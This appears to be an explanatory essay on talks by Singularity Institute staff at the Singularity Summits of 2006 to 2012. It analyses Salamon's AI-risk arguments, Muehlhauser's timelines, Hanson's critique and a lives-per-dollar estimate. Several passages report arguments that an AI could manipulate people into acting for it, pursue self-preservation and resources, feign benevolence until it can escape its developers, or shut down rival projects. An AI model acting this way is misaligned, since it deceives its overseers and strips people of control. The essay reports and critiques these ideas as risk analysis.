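# Talks by Anna Salamon and Other Singularity Institute Staff at the Singularity Summit, 2006–2012

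## The Singularity Institute, its conference and the staff who spoke there

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small nonprofit that worked on the dangers of AI more capable than people. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000, and it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran a yearly public conference, the Singularity Summit, where scientists, investors and science-fiction writers spoke about where technology was heading. A few of the speakers were institute staff, whose focus was narrower than that of most guests. They argued that smarter-than-human AI could destroy humanity, that research could make this less likely, and that the research needed money.

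The institute's official purpose changed over the years, according to the tax filings quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Until 2006 the purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The 2007 version added fostering a research community, and the 2010 version added a general aim of improving humanity's odds of surviving its future technologies. A conference fits the later wordings better than the original. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an overview from about 2010, concedes that the staff were too few to do all the necessary research and describes their job as getting it started. It lists the Summits among their ways of engaging outside talent.

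Peter Thiel, the investor and PayPal co-founder, became a donor in the winter of 2005–2006, when he matched other people's gifts to the institute up to $100,000. He joined its board of advisors in February 2006. On its page *Singularity Summit*, MIRI credits the founding of the conference to itself, Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out in 2005. Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program hosted the first Summit at the university on 13 May 2006. The co-sponsors included Thiel's firm Clarium Capital Management and the website KurzweilAI.net, according to the announcement *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006).

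Later Summits mostly ran for two days with about 25 speakers. They stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008 and then alternated between New York and the Bay Area. Emerson (2007) announced the second Summit in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, giving its theme as "Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity", and said that the organizers wanted to raise awareness of an important issue. The programme later widened, and by 2012 it included the psychologist Steven Pinker on the history of violence and the science writer Carl Zimmer on viruses.

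### Four ideas behind the staff talks

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that an AI past some threshold would be smart enough to make itself smarter, which would let it find further improvements until it far surpassed human abilities. He called this an "intelligence explosion". MIRI acknowledged that its speed depends on two opposing effects. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but the easy improvements run out.

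"Friendly AI" is the institute's name for an AI whose goals are good for humans and stay that way as it rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky (2001) worked out an early design in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The institute's standard illustration was Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that made him want to. Similarly, a Friendly AI would reject any change that it expected to spoil its goals.

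An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explained the idea at the first Summit. In the transcript, IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007), he sorts risks by how many people they would affect, how badly, and how likely they are. Existential risks rank highest on the first two measures.

Expected lives saved is the number of lives at stake multiplied by the reduction in the probability of losing them. Suppose seven billion people could die and a project lowers the chance of that by one in a million. The project then saves 7,000 lives in expectation, even though it will almost certainly make no difference.

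### What "singularity" meant

The Summit's founders disagreed about what its name referred to. Yudkowsky used one of his 2007 talks to sort out the meanings, and in an essay from the same month he divided the field into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim (Yudkowsky 2007).

Kurzweil belongs to the Accelerating Change school. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so people who judge the future by their own past underestimate how much will change. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves that can be used to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

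The Event Horizon school comes from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who coined the term "singularity". In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?* (2012), Vinge recalled suggesting the term on a panel in 1982. The school's core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. In its strong form, nobody can predict that future at all, for the same reason that nobody can predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as it does.

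Yudkowsky placed himself and I. J. Good in the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, because each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 1.1, improvements multiply until a physical limit stops them, whereas at 0.9 a single improvement starts a chain of about ten before it dies out.

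Yudkowsky complained that people mixed up the three schools of thought about the Singularity. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Anyone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts both of the other schools. Bailey (2007), reporting from the hall in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, wrote that Kurzweil's future included no AI takeover because people would have merged with their machines by then. Yudkowsky instead offered a thought experiment in which a brain sped up a million times does a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

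At the same Summit, Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress was accelerating in general, and pointed out that world economic output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 percent a year for a century. Kurzweil replied that he meant information technology, and that output figures miss how much better products have become. Norvig's objection weakens the case for Accelerating Change but has very little effect on the case for the Intelligence Explosion, which relies on a mechanism and does not need a trend. That also means the Intelligence Explosion has no trend as evidence for it. The institute's staff accepted this and forecast no date for advanced AI. They suspected that the obstacle was missing insight about software, which Moore's law would not supply.

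Kurzweil spoke at all seven Summits. Anyone who came to hear him and stayed for Yudkowsky got two quite different theories under one word.

### The staff talks

The table gives the staff appearances on MIRI's list, with each speaker's post at the time.

| Year | Speaker and post | Session |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Tyler Emerson, executive director | Introduction, with Todd Davies and Peter Thiel |
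| 2006 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, research fellow | "The Human Importance of the Intelligence Explosion" |
| 2007 | Tyler Emerson, executive director | Welcome, with Peter Thiel |
| 2007 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, research fellow | "Introducing the 'Singularity'"; "The Challenge of Friendly AI"; a group dialogue with Kurzweil |
| 2009 | Michael Vassar, president | Introduction |
| 2009 | Anna Salamon, research staff | "Shaping the Intelligence Explosion"; "How Much It Matters to Know What Matters" |
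| 2009 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, research fellow | "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks"; a panel with Thiel and Aubrey de Grey |
| 2010 | Michael Vassar, president | "The Darwinian Method" |
| 2010 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, research fellow | "Simplified Humanism and Positive Futurism"; a panel on narrow and general intelligence |
| 2011 | Eliezer Yudkowsky, research fellow | "Open Problems in Friendly Artificial Intelligence" |
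| 2011 | Michael Vassar, president | Debate with the economist Tyler Cowen on the "Great Stagnation" |
| 2012 | Luke Muehlhauser, executive director | "The Singularity, Promise and Peril" |

According to *The Explosion of Intelligence* (2007), a post on the blog Documenting the Coming Singularity, Yudkowsky's 2006 talk began with what intelligence is, then turned to AI that could use access to its own source code to write successively better versions of itself. In 2009, Vassar had a five-minute slot for an introduction and also moderated that year's panel, which opened with the question of when each man had realized he wanted to change the world. According to an unfriendly account in The New Atlantis, Yudkowsky answered that once he saw the problem "it never occurred to me not to save the world", to very scattered applause, and added that he would otherwise be studying human rationality.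 The writer found him condescending and thought the audience was uneasy with him.

No one in the table spoke in 2008, but one speaker that year, Ben Goertzel of the company Novamente, held an institute post. He talked about OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI that a grant from the institute had helped to start. He had been the institute's director of research since 2007. According to Timelines, his work for the institute was limited to OpenCog and related projects, and he gave up the title in 2010, after Emerson had left and the institute had lost interest in the project. The 2009 programme, which an attendee copied out in *Video of Intel guy who talks about programmable matter* (Kittross, 2009), lists him under Novamente. It seems fairest to treat him as an outside researcher with an institute title, so the counts that follow leave him out.

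The institute's list has 31 entries for 2009. Staff gave four of them, including Vassar's introduction, and Yudkowsky sat on one panel. The list has 17 entries for 2012, of which one, Muehlhauser's, is by a member of staff. Including Julia Galef would make two. She spoke that year as president of the Center for Applied Rationality, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Circa 2012*, and the institute had announced the center's name in its progress report that spring. Over all seven years, staff appear in 17 of 148 entries, including welcomes and panels, and counting Goertzel would add at most five. These numbers are slightly uncertain because the list has gaps. For instance, it omits a talk by Ned Seeman on DNA that appears in the 2009 programme.

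The staff got good speaking slots, at least in 2009. Salamon gave the first full talk on the opening morning and the last talk of the conference. Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* called her closing talk "very nice" and described Yudkowsky's only as "his usual thing on cognitive biases".

### What Yudkowsky wanted researchers to work on

In his 2007 talk on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky asked the audience to imagine the ancient Greeks building an AI and giving it their values. As Bailey told it, that AI would have vetoed a civilization that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. Presumably our own values have similar faults that we cannot see. So a researcher cannot just write down the values people hold now, and has to find a procedure that lets an AI's values improve and keeps them from getting worse. MIRI later listed some candidate procedures, including an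 instruction to do what we would have told the AI to do if we knew everything it knew.

Yudkowsky's own research at the time was on a different part of the problem, which he described in a short introductory talk as the stability of goals in AI that modifies itself (Yudkowsky, 2007). He said that almost no one was paying serious attention to the issue. According to the institute's overview, an AI might have to make a million successive changes to its code without a single catastrophic one. If the changes are independent, a 99 percent chance of getting through all of them requires that each go wrong no more than about once in a hundred million times. Stability also seems to conflict with moral progress. If there is a solution, it is for the AI to keep its procedure for arriving at values fixed and let the values themselves change.

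By 2011 the requests had become more technical. Readers discussing the talk under *Official videos from the Singularity Summit* quoted several items from Yudkowsky's list of open problems. He wanted an extension of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. He also wanted a theory of logical uncertainty, or how a reasoner with limited time should bet on mathematical statements it has not yet worked out. Finally, he asked how to derive a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, from a psychologically realistic model of how a person decides.

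One commenter objected that economists already infer preferences from choices, and that some of the other items were only parts of the general problem of building a machine that maximizes something. He has a point about the existing field. However, revealed preference theory starts from what people choose, while Yudkowsky was asking about a model of the process behind the choice, including its mistakes.

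A bigger worry is that outsiders could use little of the research programme. In *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*, Muehlhauser (2012) admitted that the institute had not yet explained much of its technical research agenda, and argued that much of it should stay secret, like the DNA of a synthetic supervirus. He estimated that a proper document on the part that was safe to publish would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000. So at the last Summit the institute was still asking for support for a research programme it had not written up.

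### Recordings, transcripts and notes

The institute's page links to audio of most of the talks and transcripts of many. MIRI's *Index of Transcripts* (2013) credits volunteers with making the transcripts. Every solo talk by Yudkowsky, Vassar, Salamon and Muehlhauser has a transcript. The page offers only audio for Emerson's two welcomes and the talks from 2008. It links to a transcript but no recording of Yudkowsky's 2010 talk, and to neither for Vassar's debate with Cowen.

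The transcripts vary depending on who made them. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) thanked Drew Reynolds for the transcript. In late 2011, volunteers used the comments under *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* to divide up the transcription backlog, and one mentioned rewording Bostrom's talk to about a third of its length. The 2012 transcripts look more careful. The transcript of Vinge's talk lists its two transcribers and includes laughter and audience questions, but it gives the novelist David Brin as "David Grinn" and the protein-folding game Foldit as "Folded". Such a transcript is good evidence of what a speaker argued and, nearly always, of the words used, but the recording is more reliable for names and figures.

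The notes an attendee typed during Salamon's *Shaping the intelligence explosion* are much rougher. They begin with "1. Good", apparently a truncated reference to I. J. Good. They put the fastest transistors at about a thousand times the speed of neurons, when the real ratio is in the millions or higher. At one point they reverse her argument, so that she finds it unlikely that a superintelligence "would be able to find a better use" for our atoms and air. They preserve the order of her claims and most of her examples, including the starfish and the pineapples, but not her exact words or her numbers.

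## The argument from general principles: Salamon in 2009 and Muehlhauser in 2012

Salamon opened the 2009 Summit by claiming that intelligence can radically transform the world, that an intelligence explosion may be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill us and destroy practically everything we care about, and that a controlled one could save us, which is difficult but worth the effort. The live notes garble some of her reasoning, but the blogger David Wood posted a summary the same day with these four claims in almost the same words, so their wording is fairly reliable.

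Salamon asked how anyone could say anything about advanced AI without knowing who would build it, when, or how it would work. She looked for features that turn up by many different routes. If evolution started again from scratch, the animals would be different, but many would probably still have eyes and some way of storing energy. Digital codes have likewise appeared in DNA, writing and computer memory. Salamon tried to rely only on features of this kind, and told the audience that she would leave out Moore's law and other models of accelerating change. Like her colleagues, she gave no date for AI.

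### Intelligence as leverage

Salamon compared intelligence to Archimedes' lever. She argued that for almost any goal, the world's current arrangement of matter is not the best possible one, and a smarter agent is better at finding improvements and ways to reach them. Humans got from stone tools to Starbucks this way. A machine could start with very little physical power, perhaps only control of the pixels on a screen that someone was looking at. She pointed out that people talk their boyfriends and girlfriends into all sorts of things, and said a clever enough AI could use human arms and legs until it had built something better.

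Salamon also argued that nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to build more intelligence. A child who might become a chemist or a doctor should get an education, sleep and a good social network in either case. More intelligence is useful in the same way, provided the new intelligence shares the agent's goals.

Three years later, Muehlhauser and Salamon covered much of the same ground, with references, in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012). They took a more careful version of the child example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and from Bostrom, arguing that almost any advanced AI, whatever its final goal, would have reason to preserve itself and that goal, become more intelligent and acquire resources.

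To suggest how far intelligence might exceed ours, Salamon described AIXI, an ideal reasoner devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who also spoke that weekend. AIXI predicts by Solomonoff induction, the method that Yudkowsky later wanted to extend. A program *n* bits long that fits the data gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so ten extra bits cut the weight by a factor of about a thousand. AIXI then chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all the weighted programs. Salamon said it could work out the laws of physics from a video of the auditorium.

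According to the live notes, AIXI "can be run by computers", which is wrong. No general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever output the observed data or run forever, so no computer can calculate AIXI's weights exactly. The error may be the note-taker's, since Salamon called AIXI a theoretical toy, and Muehlhauser and Salamon correctly describe it as incomputable. They also cite a computable approximation that learned tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker game and Pac-Man from scratch.

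AIXI is good evidence of how much an ideal reasoner could learn from data, but not of what a physical machine could do. Salamon's argument about physical machines relied on evolution. That slow, blind process raised human intelligence until culture could take over, perhaps 100,000 years ago, and culture then moved too fast for evolution to add much. We would therefore expect humans to be close to the minimum intelligence needed for culture. She quoted Vassar's version, that humans are "the stupidest a system could be, and still be generally intelligent". This is a decent reason to think that systems more intelligent than humans are possible, but it doesn't indicate how much more intelligent engineers could make them.

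### Would the change be sudden?

Salamon's argument for rapid progress began with hardware. If someone had a working emulation of a human brain (a computer simulation detailed enough to think as the brain does), running it on five times the hardware might make it five times as fast. The first digital mind would be hard to make, but making a second would only require copying the software. Her colleague Steve Rayhawk called this "instant intelligence; just add hardware". Digital minds could also be improved faster than people. Changing a person through upbringing takes about 20 years and often has unexpected results, whereas a researcher could alter a digital mind, test it in minutes and copy whichever version did best. The resulting minds could then work on the next round of improvements.

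Copying doesn't by itself imply a sudden jump, because the copies need hardware to run on. Salamon saw this, and contrasted an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run with one that runs on an ordinary computer. A thousand copies of the first would cost $365 billion a year, while there could be billions of copies of the second. MIRI's overview, which Salamon co-wrote, gave a reason to expect the cheaper case: if software is what's lacking, surplus hardware may have built up by the time someone writes it.

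Copies also help only with work they can divide among themselves. Muehlhauser and Salamon made this qualification in 2012, and in a footnote they borrowed a point about bottlenecks from the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose AI design consists of many equally long tasks, done one after another, and AI does a fraction *p* of them instantly. The work as a whole then goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Going from 50 to 51 percent automation raises the speed from 2 to 2.04 times the original, while going from 98 to 99 percent raises it from 50 to 100 times. At 100 percent, the human bottleneck disappears. In this model, automation can rise steadily for years with modest results and then produce large gains very quickly, so modest early results are only weak evidence against claim two.

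They also had some evidence about software. The chess computer Deep Blue used about 1.5 trillion instructions per second to play at Garry Kasparov's level in 1997, and Deep Junior reached that level in 2003 with a hundredth as many. But human programmers made this hundredfold gain in six years, and the better chess program did not help them write the next one.

The chapter is more cautious than the talk about the speed of an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon noted a significant debate over how fast and how local the takeoff would be, but declined to enter it. They claimed only "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow human-level AI. That may be enough for the practical argument, because MIRI worried that AI could improve faster than researchers and policy-makers developed safety measures, and this could happen over several years.

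Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, ranked Hanson among the most informed critics of a "local" intelligence explosion, in which one small team and its AI start with tiny resources, find a big innovation and race ahead of everyone else. Hanson doubts that a single project would capture the gains, but he doesn't object to the idea of abrupt change. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he used historical estimates in which world output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past seven millennia, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. Another speed-up of the same size would cut the doubling time to three months.

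An economist writing for Econlib agreed with Hanson that any superintelligence would arrive gradually and in many places, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible at all. The economist remarked that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination, which is a fair criticism of claim two in particular. General principles can identify ways for AI to speed up its own development, but the actual speed depends on running costs, how much of the work people still have to do, and how quickly the easy improvements run out.

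### Better uses for our atoms

The third claim builds on the first. Powerful AI would rearrange its surroundings, and most ways of rearranging a human being would kill that person. Salamon then considered some reasons people give for expecting an AI to spare us.

One hope is that AI would trade with us, since even a much weaker party usually has something worth buying. Salamon replied that an AI that wanted trading partners could design better ones, and Wood adds in a summary that it could make them out of our parts. She compared us to an old Apple IIe computer, which still has uses but is worth less to most people than the desk space it takes up. Another hope is that AI would leave us alone, as we leave ants and bacteria alone. But humans have left fewer things alone as they have found more uses for them. Some people would be content if AI absorbed our culture, but Salamon thought an AI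 was more likely to scrap it, like obsolete code. People enjoy fruit and dung beetles enjoy dung because of their particular receptors, and she saw curiosity, play and love as similarly accidental traits that a designer of minds could change.

This argument is about most possible goals, but developers will not pick a goal at random. Most possible arrangements of steel and concrete would collapse under a truck, but nearly all bridges stay up because engineers choose the arrangements. The space of possible minds is therefore a poor guide to the AI that a company would build. Salamon allowed for this by exempting AI that someone had specifically designed not to destroy us. She needed to show that developers who tried to design such an AI would probably fail.

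Muehlhauser and Salamon developed this point further in writing. They argued that human preferences are so complex and fragile that specifying them may be extraordinarily difficult, and that teaching them by reward and punishment may be no easier. An AI with a slightly wrong goal would still have a reason to acquire resources, including the ones that keep people alive. The bridge comparison also has limits. Engineers learned a lot from bridges that fell down, while an AI failure might leave nobody to learn from it. Unlike a bridge, an AI might also behave better when inspected. MIRI warned that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it was powerful enough to stop pretending, since its developers would otherwise destroy it.

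These arguments are much better than counting possible goals, but they leave out how close to right a goal has to be. If a rough approximation to human values were good enough, and developers could reach one by ordinary trial and error, most of the danger would go away. The chapter cites other papers for the claim that getting the goal right is difficult, but does not demonstrate it. It also softened Salamon's slogan that an uncontrolled explosion would kill us, saying instead that one "could destroy everything we value". But elsewhere it calls human extinction the default outcome.

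### Designing one mind

Salamon compared controlling an intelligence explosion already under way to controlling an atomic bomb as it goes off. People would have to control it beforehand by choosing which mind to start with. They would need one design that they could predict and that reliably did what they wanted. This would not require a theory of how every possible mind behaves, just as a bridge builder does not need a theory of every possible bridge. She stressed that this was different from putting an AI in a cage, because the AI would use all its intelligence to pursue the goal they gave it.

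MIRI used Deep Blue again to explain how anyone could predict a mind smarter than their own. Nobody can tell from Deep Blue's program that it will beat Kasparov, but a reader of the program might see that it searches for winning positions rather than losing ones. So a designer may be able to guarantee what an AI is trying to do without being able to guarantee the outcome.

This works for a program whose goal someone wrote down. Muehlhauser and Salamon acknowledged that brain-inspired AI, and AI produced by simulated evolution, might have no clear "slot" for a goal. The caveat matters because companies now build their leading systems by training large neural networks, and nobody can read such a network's goals from its code. Claim four always depended on researchers finding a design of the right kind, which Salamon called a tall order.

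Salamon also addressed an old fear from folklore, that a wish-granting power would freeze people in a pleasant, permanent state. She said that if you would regret such a future, it lacks something you value, and an AI with your values would not create it. Her reply depends entirely on giving the AI the right values.

The research she asked for followed from this:

- moral psychology, to find out what people actually value
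- theoretical computer science, including models of prediction
- the study of how humans make decisions
- ways to be sure that a design is right, because there might be no second attempt

The notes are choppy here and mention "other" additions without naming them. They end with her inviting people to talk to her at the break. The following year's overview had a broader list, which added emulations of individual people with known motivations, models of how AI might grow, better forecasting, and ways to avoid an arms race that the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win.

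### Muehlhauser's case against "never"

Salamon assumed that science would continue and eventually produce AI at least as capable as people. At the last Summit, Muehlhauser, who had joined the institute as a researcher the year before, argued for that assumption. According to 33rd Square's *Luke Muehlhauser Discusses The Singularity And Super-Human AI* (2012), he argued against skeptics who think superhuman AI will always be beyond technology, and warned that people who predict what machines can't do are "going to end up on the wrong side of history".

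His talk therefore started a step earlier than Salamon's, with people who say "never", while she was addressing people who might accept powerful AI and expect it to turn out fine. His warning about history appeals to the skeptics' bad track record, which is a reasonable way to argue against "never" because a single success refutes it. It doesn't help with predicting dates, since the optimists have a bad record too. The 2012 chapter cites Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

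In the chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon also tried to address timing, which she had left out in 2009. One of their methods treats each year since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the founding event of AI research, as the toss of a biased coin, with heads meaning that human-level AI arrives. By 2012 there had been 56 tails. The probability of that run is only 0.3 percent if the chance of heads is 10 percent a year, but about 57 percent if it is 1 percent a year. The record is therefore evidence against a high yearly chance of AI, but it hardly distinguishes an average wait of 200 years from one of two million. If every bias was equally likely to begin with, the chance of at least one head by 2100 is about 60 percent. Muehlhauser and Salamon did not make this calculation. They offered the model only as a starting point and warned that a different starting date gives a different answer.

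They then listed things that could slow progress, such as the end of Moore's law, discoveries becoming harder to make, the collapse of society or a decision not to build AI. They weighed these against better algorithms, larger datasets, economic incentives and the advantage of building AI first. They concluded that it would be a mistake to be 90 percent confident either that AI would arrive within the century or that it would not. They called this judgement reasonable but not scientific, which seems about right.

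The kind of help requested had also changed by then. MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012), sent a few weeks after the Summit, pointed readers to an article by Muehlhauser on open problems. The three it named were a decision theory that can be applied to itself, the best starting probabilities for a Bayesian reasoner, and a utility function that stays stable when the AI's picture of what the world consists of changes. (An AI built to maximize some quantity of atoms, for example, would need a way to decide what to do if its physics no longer included atoms.) Salamon had asked for psychologists as well as computer scientists, but these problems are almost entirely for mathematicians and philosophers.

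### Hanson on our descendants

Hanson's published reply to the chapter criticizes the idea of control and sets aside the speed of takeoff. He argued that humanity's power has grown, that its growth has accelerated in large jumps, and that values have changed faster when power grew faster, so people increasingly live to see descendants who are stronger than they are and want different things. He rewrote a passage from Muehlhauser and Salamon, replacing "machines" with "descendants", to show how little their worry depends on AI.

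He called their remedy "value totalitarianism". He thought they wanted the world to hold back the growth of its capacities until someone could be sure of controlling the values of whatever came next. Either every team would have to agree on good values, or the first successful team would have to adopt them and then stop all the others. He doubted this was feasible and was wary of the power it would require, but he granted that it should be among the options.

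Muehlhauser and Salamon had already answered part of this in a footnote, arguing that earlier conflicts between generations did not threaten human extinction, but this one might. A later post that reprints the reply, *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, adds a response on their behalf. The poster argued that calling a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child would not be a reason to treat it like one. The poster also argued that developers determine an AI's values whatever they do, so making it friendly is no more brainwashing than making it unfriendly.

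Hanson's worry about power is harder to dismiss than the charge of brainwashing. Muehlhauser and Salamon recommended "differential intellectual progress", which means advancing safety research faster than research that makes AI more capable, rather than a general halt. But they also wrote that a Friendly AI with enough of a lead could permanently prevent anyone from creating an unsafe one. An AI able to do that could shut down any competing project in the world, and the people who chose its goals would have chosen for everybody. So Hanson's reply barely weakens claim three, but he identifies a serious drawback of claim four that Salamon had not mentioned in her talk.

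### The second and third claims in 2026

There is now some direct evidence on claim two. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). That looks much like the bottleneck in the 2012 footnote. At the end of November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and neither shows what would happen once the work no longer needed people. Claim three still rests mainly on argument. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated it for a general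 audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title makes the stronger claim, as Salamon's "would" did, where the 2012 chapter had said "could".

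## Salamon's estimate of lives saved per dollar

Salamon's opening talk gave reasons to fear advanced AI but very few numbers. She gave some in the last talk of the 2009 Summit, "How Much It Matters to Know What Matters: A Back of the Envelope Calculation". The Summit took place in New York on 3–4 October (Ross, 2009, *Singularity Summit 2009*).

Salamon began by saying that people act from roles more than from goals, and that a little strategic thinking would get them much more of what they want, according to The New Atlantis (2009). Her example was people who spend four years in medical school because the role of doctor matters to them, without first looking up salaries. The reporter asked why a role couldn't be a goal. That is a fair objection to the example, since someone who wants to be a doctor hasn't made a mistake by ignoring the pay. Her point works better for donors, because someone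 who wants to save lives but gives to whatever charity people like them usually support may save far fewer than they could.

Her remedy was to write down rough estimates, and about seven minutes into the talk she gave two rules for doing so. The first was to make the estimate explicit even if it is inaccurate. The second was not to trust it too much, since it contains many simplifications and guesses, but to recalculate more carefully if the stakes might be high. These are sensible rules for deciding what to investigate. If a quick calculation makes one project look a thousand times better than the alternatives, the calculation is worth a week of checking even if the number is probably wrong.

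### The calculation

A listener restated Salamon's inputs in the post *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*. There are four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds advanced AI before humanity dies out in another way | 80% | 80% |
| AI without safeguards kills us | 80% | 64% |
| People manage to make safeguards | 40% | 25.6% |
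| Current work is what saves us | 30% | 7.68% |

The product matches the 7 percent that The New Atlantis reported. It is the chance that current work saves the world, not the chance of the world ending, as the reporter guessed. These inputs imply a much higher chance of disaster. With the current work, the chance that AI kills everyone is 38 percent (64 percent times the 60 percent chance that safeguards fail). Without it, the chance that safeguards succeed drops from 40 to 28 percent, and the chance of disaster rises to 46 percent.

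Salamon then multiplied by the number of lives at stake, which she put at about 7 billion. In her opening talk she had used 6.7 billion and had also mentioned future descendants. Seven percent of 7 billion is 490 million expected lives saved. She divided this to get "something like 800 lives" per half day of work, and the same per $100 of funding. A commenter quoted the line from the transcript under a fundraising post by the Singularity Institute (2011), and added that the slide made the same point.

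The total cost she had in mind can be worked out from these figures, although this arithmetic is not hers. If she spread 490 million lives evenly over the work, 800 lives per $100 implies a total of about $61 million, and 800 lives per half day implies 612,500 half days, or about 1,225 years of full-time work at 250 days a year. The two totals agree if a year of work costs $50,000, which seems about right for a small nonprofit. At 800 lives per $100, saving a life costs 12.5 cents. One percentage point of risk is 70 million living people, so lowering the risk by one point would cost $8.75 million.

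Most of the inputs could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. Halving each of the first three probabilities still leaves one life saved per dollar. The result depends much more on the 30 percent and the $61 million, which together imply that a fairly small research effort has a good chance of deciding whether humanity survives. Saving a life would cost $125 if the same work cost $61 billion, or if instead the chance that current work makes the difference were 0.03 percent. Someone guessing that chance could easily write 30 percent when the truth was 0.03 percent, because there is nothing to check either number against.

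Dividing evenly also gives the average effect of the money, while a donor needs to know the effect of the next $100, which could be very different. Early funding might pay for the easy results and leave later donors with the hard ones, or the first $50 million might achieve nothing until the last $11 million completes the work.

The listener who restated the inputs also noticed that Salamon's calculation has no term for harm. Because it multiplies positive probabilities, its result can never be negative. He gave a 20 percent chance to a world where intelligence is "conceptually clean" and a 60 percent chance to one where it is messy and AI works partly by experiment. For the clean world he kept Salamon's figures, which gave 7 percent times 20 percent, or 1.4 percent. For the messy world he lowered three of them and got about 3 percent times 60 percent, or 1.8 percent. The two results are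 nearly equal, but the work that helps in one world may do harm in the other. He thought the institute was betting on clean AI and discouraging work on the messy kind, so a donation to it might lead to deaths if AI turned out messy. Another commenter saw no reason why both kinds of research couldn't coexist.

Salamon ended by telling the audience to think "damn hard" about the benefits and risks of the Singularity, and to fund AI research and the institute. The New Atlantis called it "a very underwhelming end to the summit".

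### Whether to believe such a number

The figure came up again in 2011, when the institute was raising money for its research and the next Summit. Peter Wildeford, commenting on the fundraising post, called 8 lives per dollar "an awful, awful lot" and said he would give to the institute if it was true. A skeptic answered that a back-of-the-envelope calculation with a result like that is probably wrong. He or she made the Bayesian argument that such an extreme figure should start with a low probability, so believing it takes a lot of evidence, and a sketchy argument isn't much evidence. Someone else replied that estimates are all anyone has to go on, and that a world where small efforts have huge effects didn't seem so unlikely from the outside.

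An invented example shows how much the result depends on the donor's initial beliefs. Suppose a donor initially thinks that a very good charity saves one life per $1,000, give or take a factor of ten, and that Salamon's method is accurate to within a factor of 100. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the donor's central estimate after hearing the talk should be about one life per $170. If the donor's initial uncertainty about charities is also a factor of 100, the central estimate should be about one life per $11. In both cases, the donor should revise the initial estimate a lot but still end up far from Salamon's 12.5 cents per life.

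The method's error may be larger than a factor of 100. In 2009 the philosopher Peter Singer said that a donor could save a life for $200. Within a few years GiveWell, which evaluates charities, was estimating up to $1,600 for a charity that hands out mosquito nets, and it expected that number to rise. These estimates differed by a factor of eight even though they were for existing health programs with data. AI safety research had no record of lives saved on which to base an estimate.

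The skeptic also suspected that unlimited funding for research on all existential risks might lower the total risk by only about 1 percent. One percentage point is 70 million lives, so if that reduction took $10 billion, each life saved would cost about $143. That is more than a thousand times Salamon's estimate, but only about a tenth of what it costs to save a life with mosquito nets. The skeptic therefore had good reasons to reject her estimate, but not to refuse to donate.

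### Kruel's version and Salamon's revision

In September 2013 Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of the institute, published a list of numbers on his blog. One entry, with Salamon's name after it, was "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". The figure later came up in a discussion of overconfident claims about charity.

Salamon's defenders objected that she meant work on AI risk in general, and that Kruel had left out her warnings. Her critics answered that the number was on her slide and that the whole talk was available for context. Kruel did change her meaning, since she said "funding" without saying whose. But she asked for money for the institute minutes later, and the listener who wrote up her inputs also took the 7 percent to be about the institute's own work. Few other organizations were working on AI risk in 2009, so the difference probably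 seemed smaller to her audience than it did to readers in 2013.

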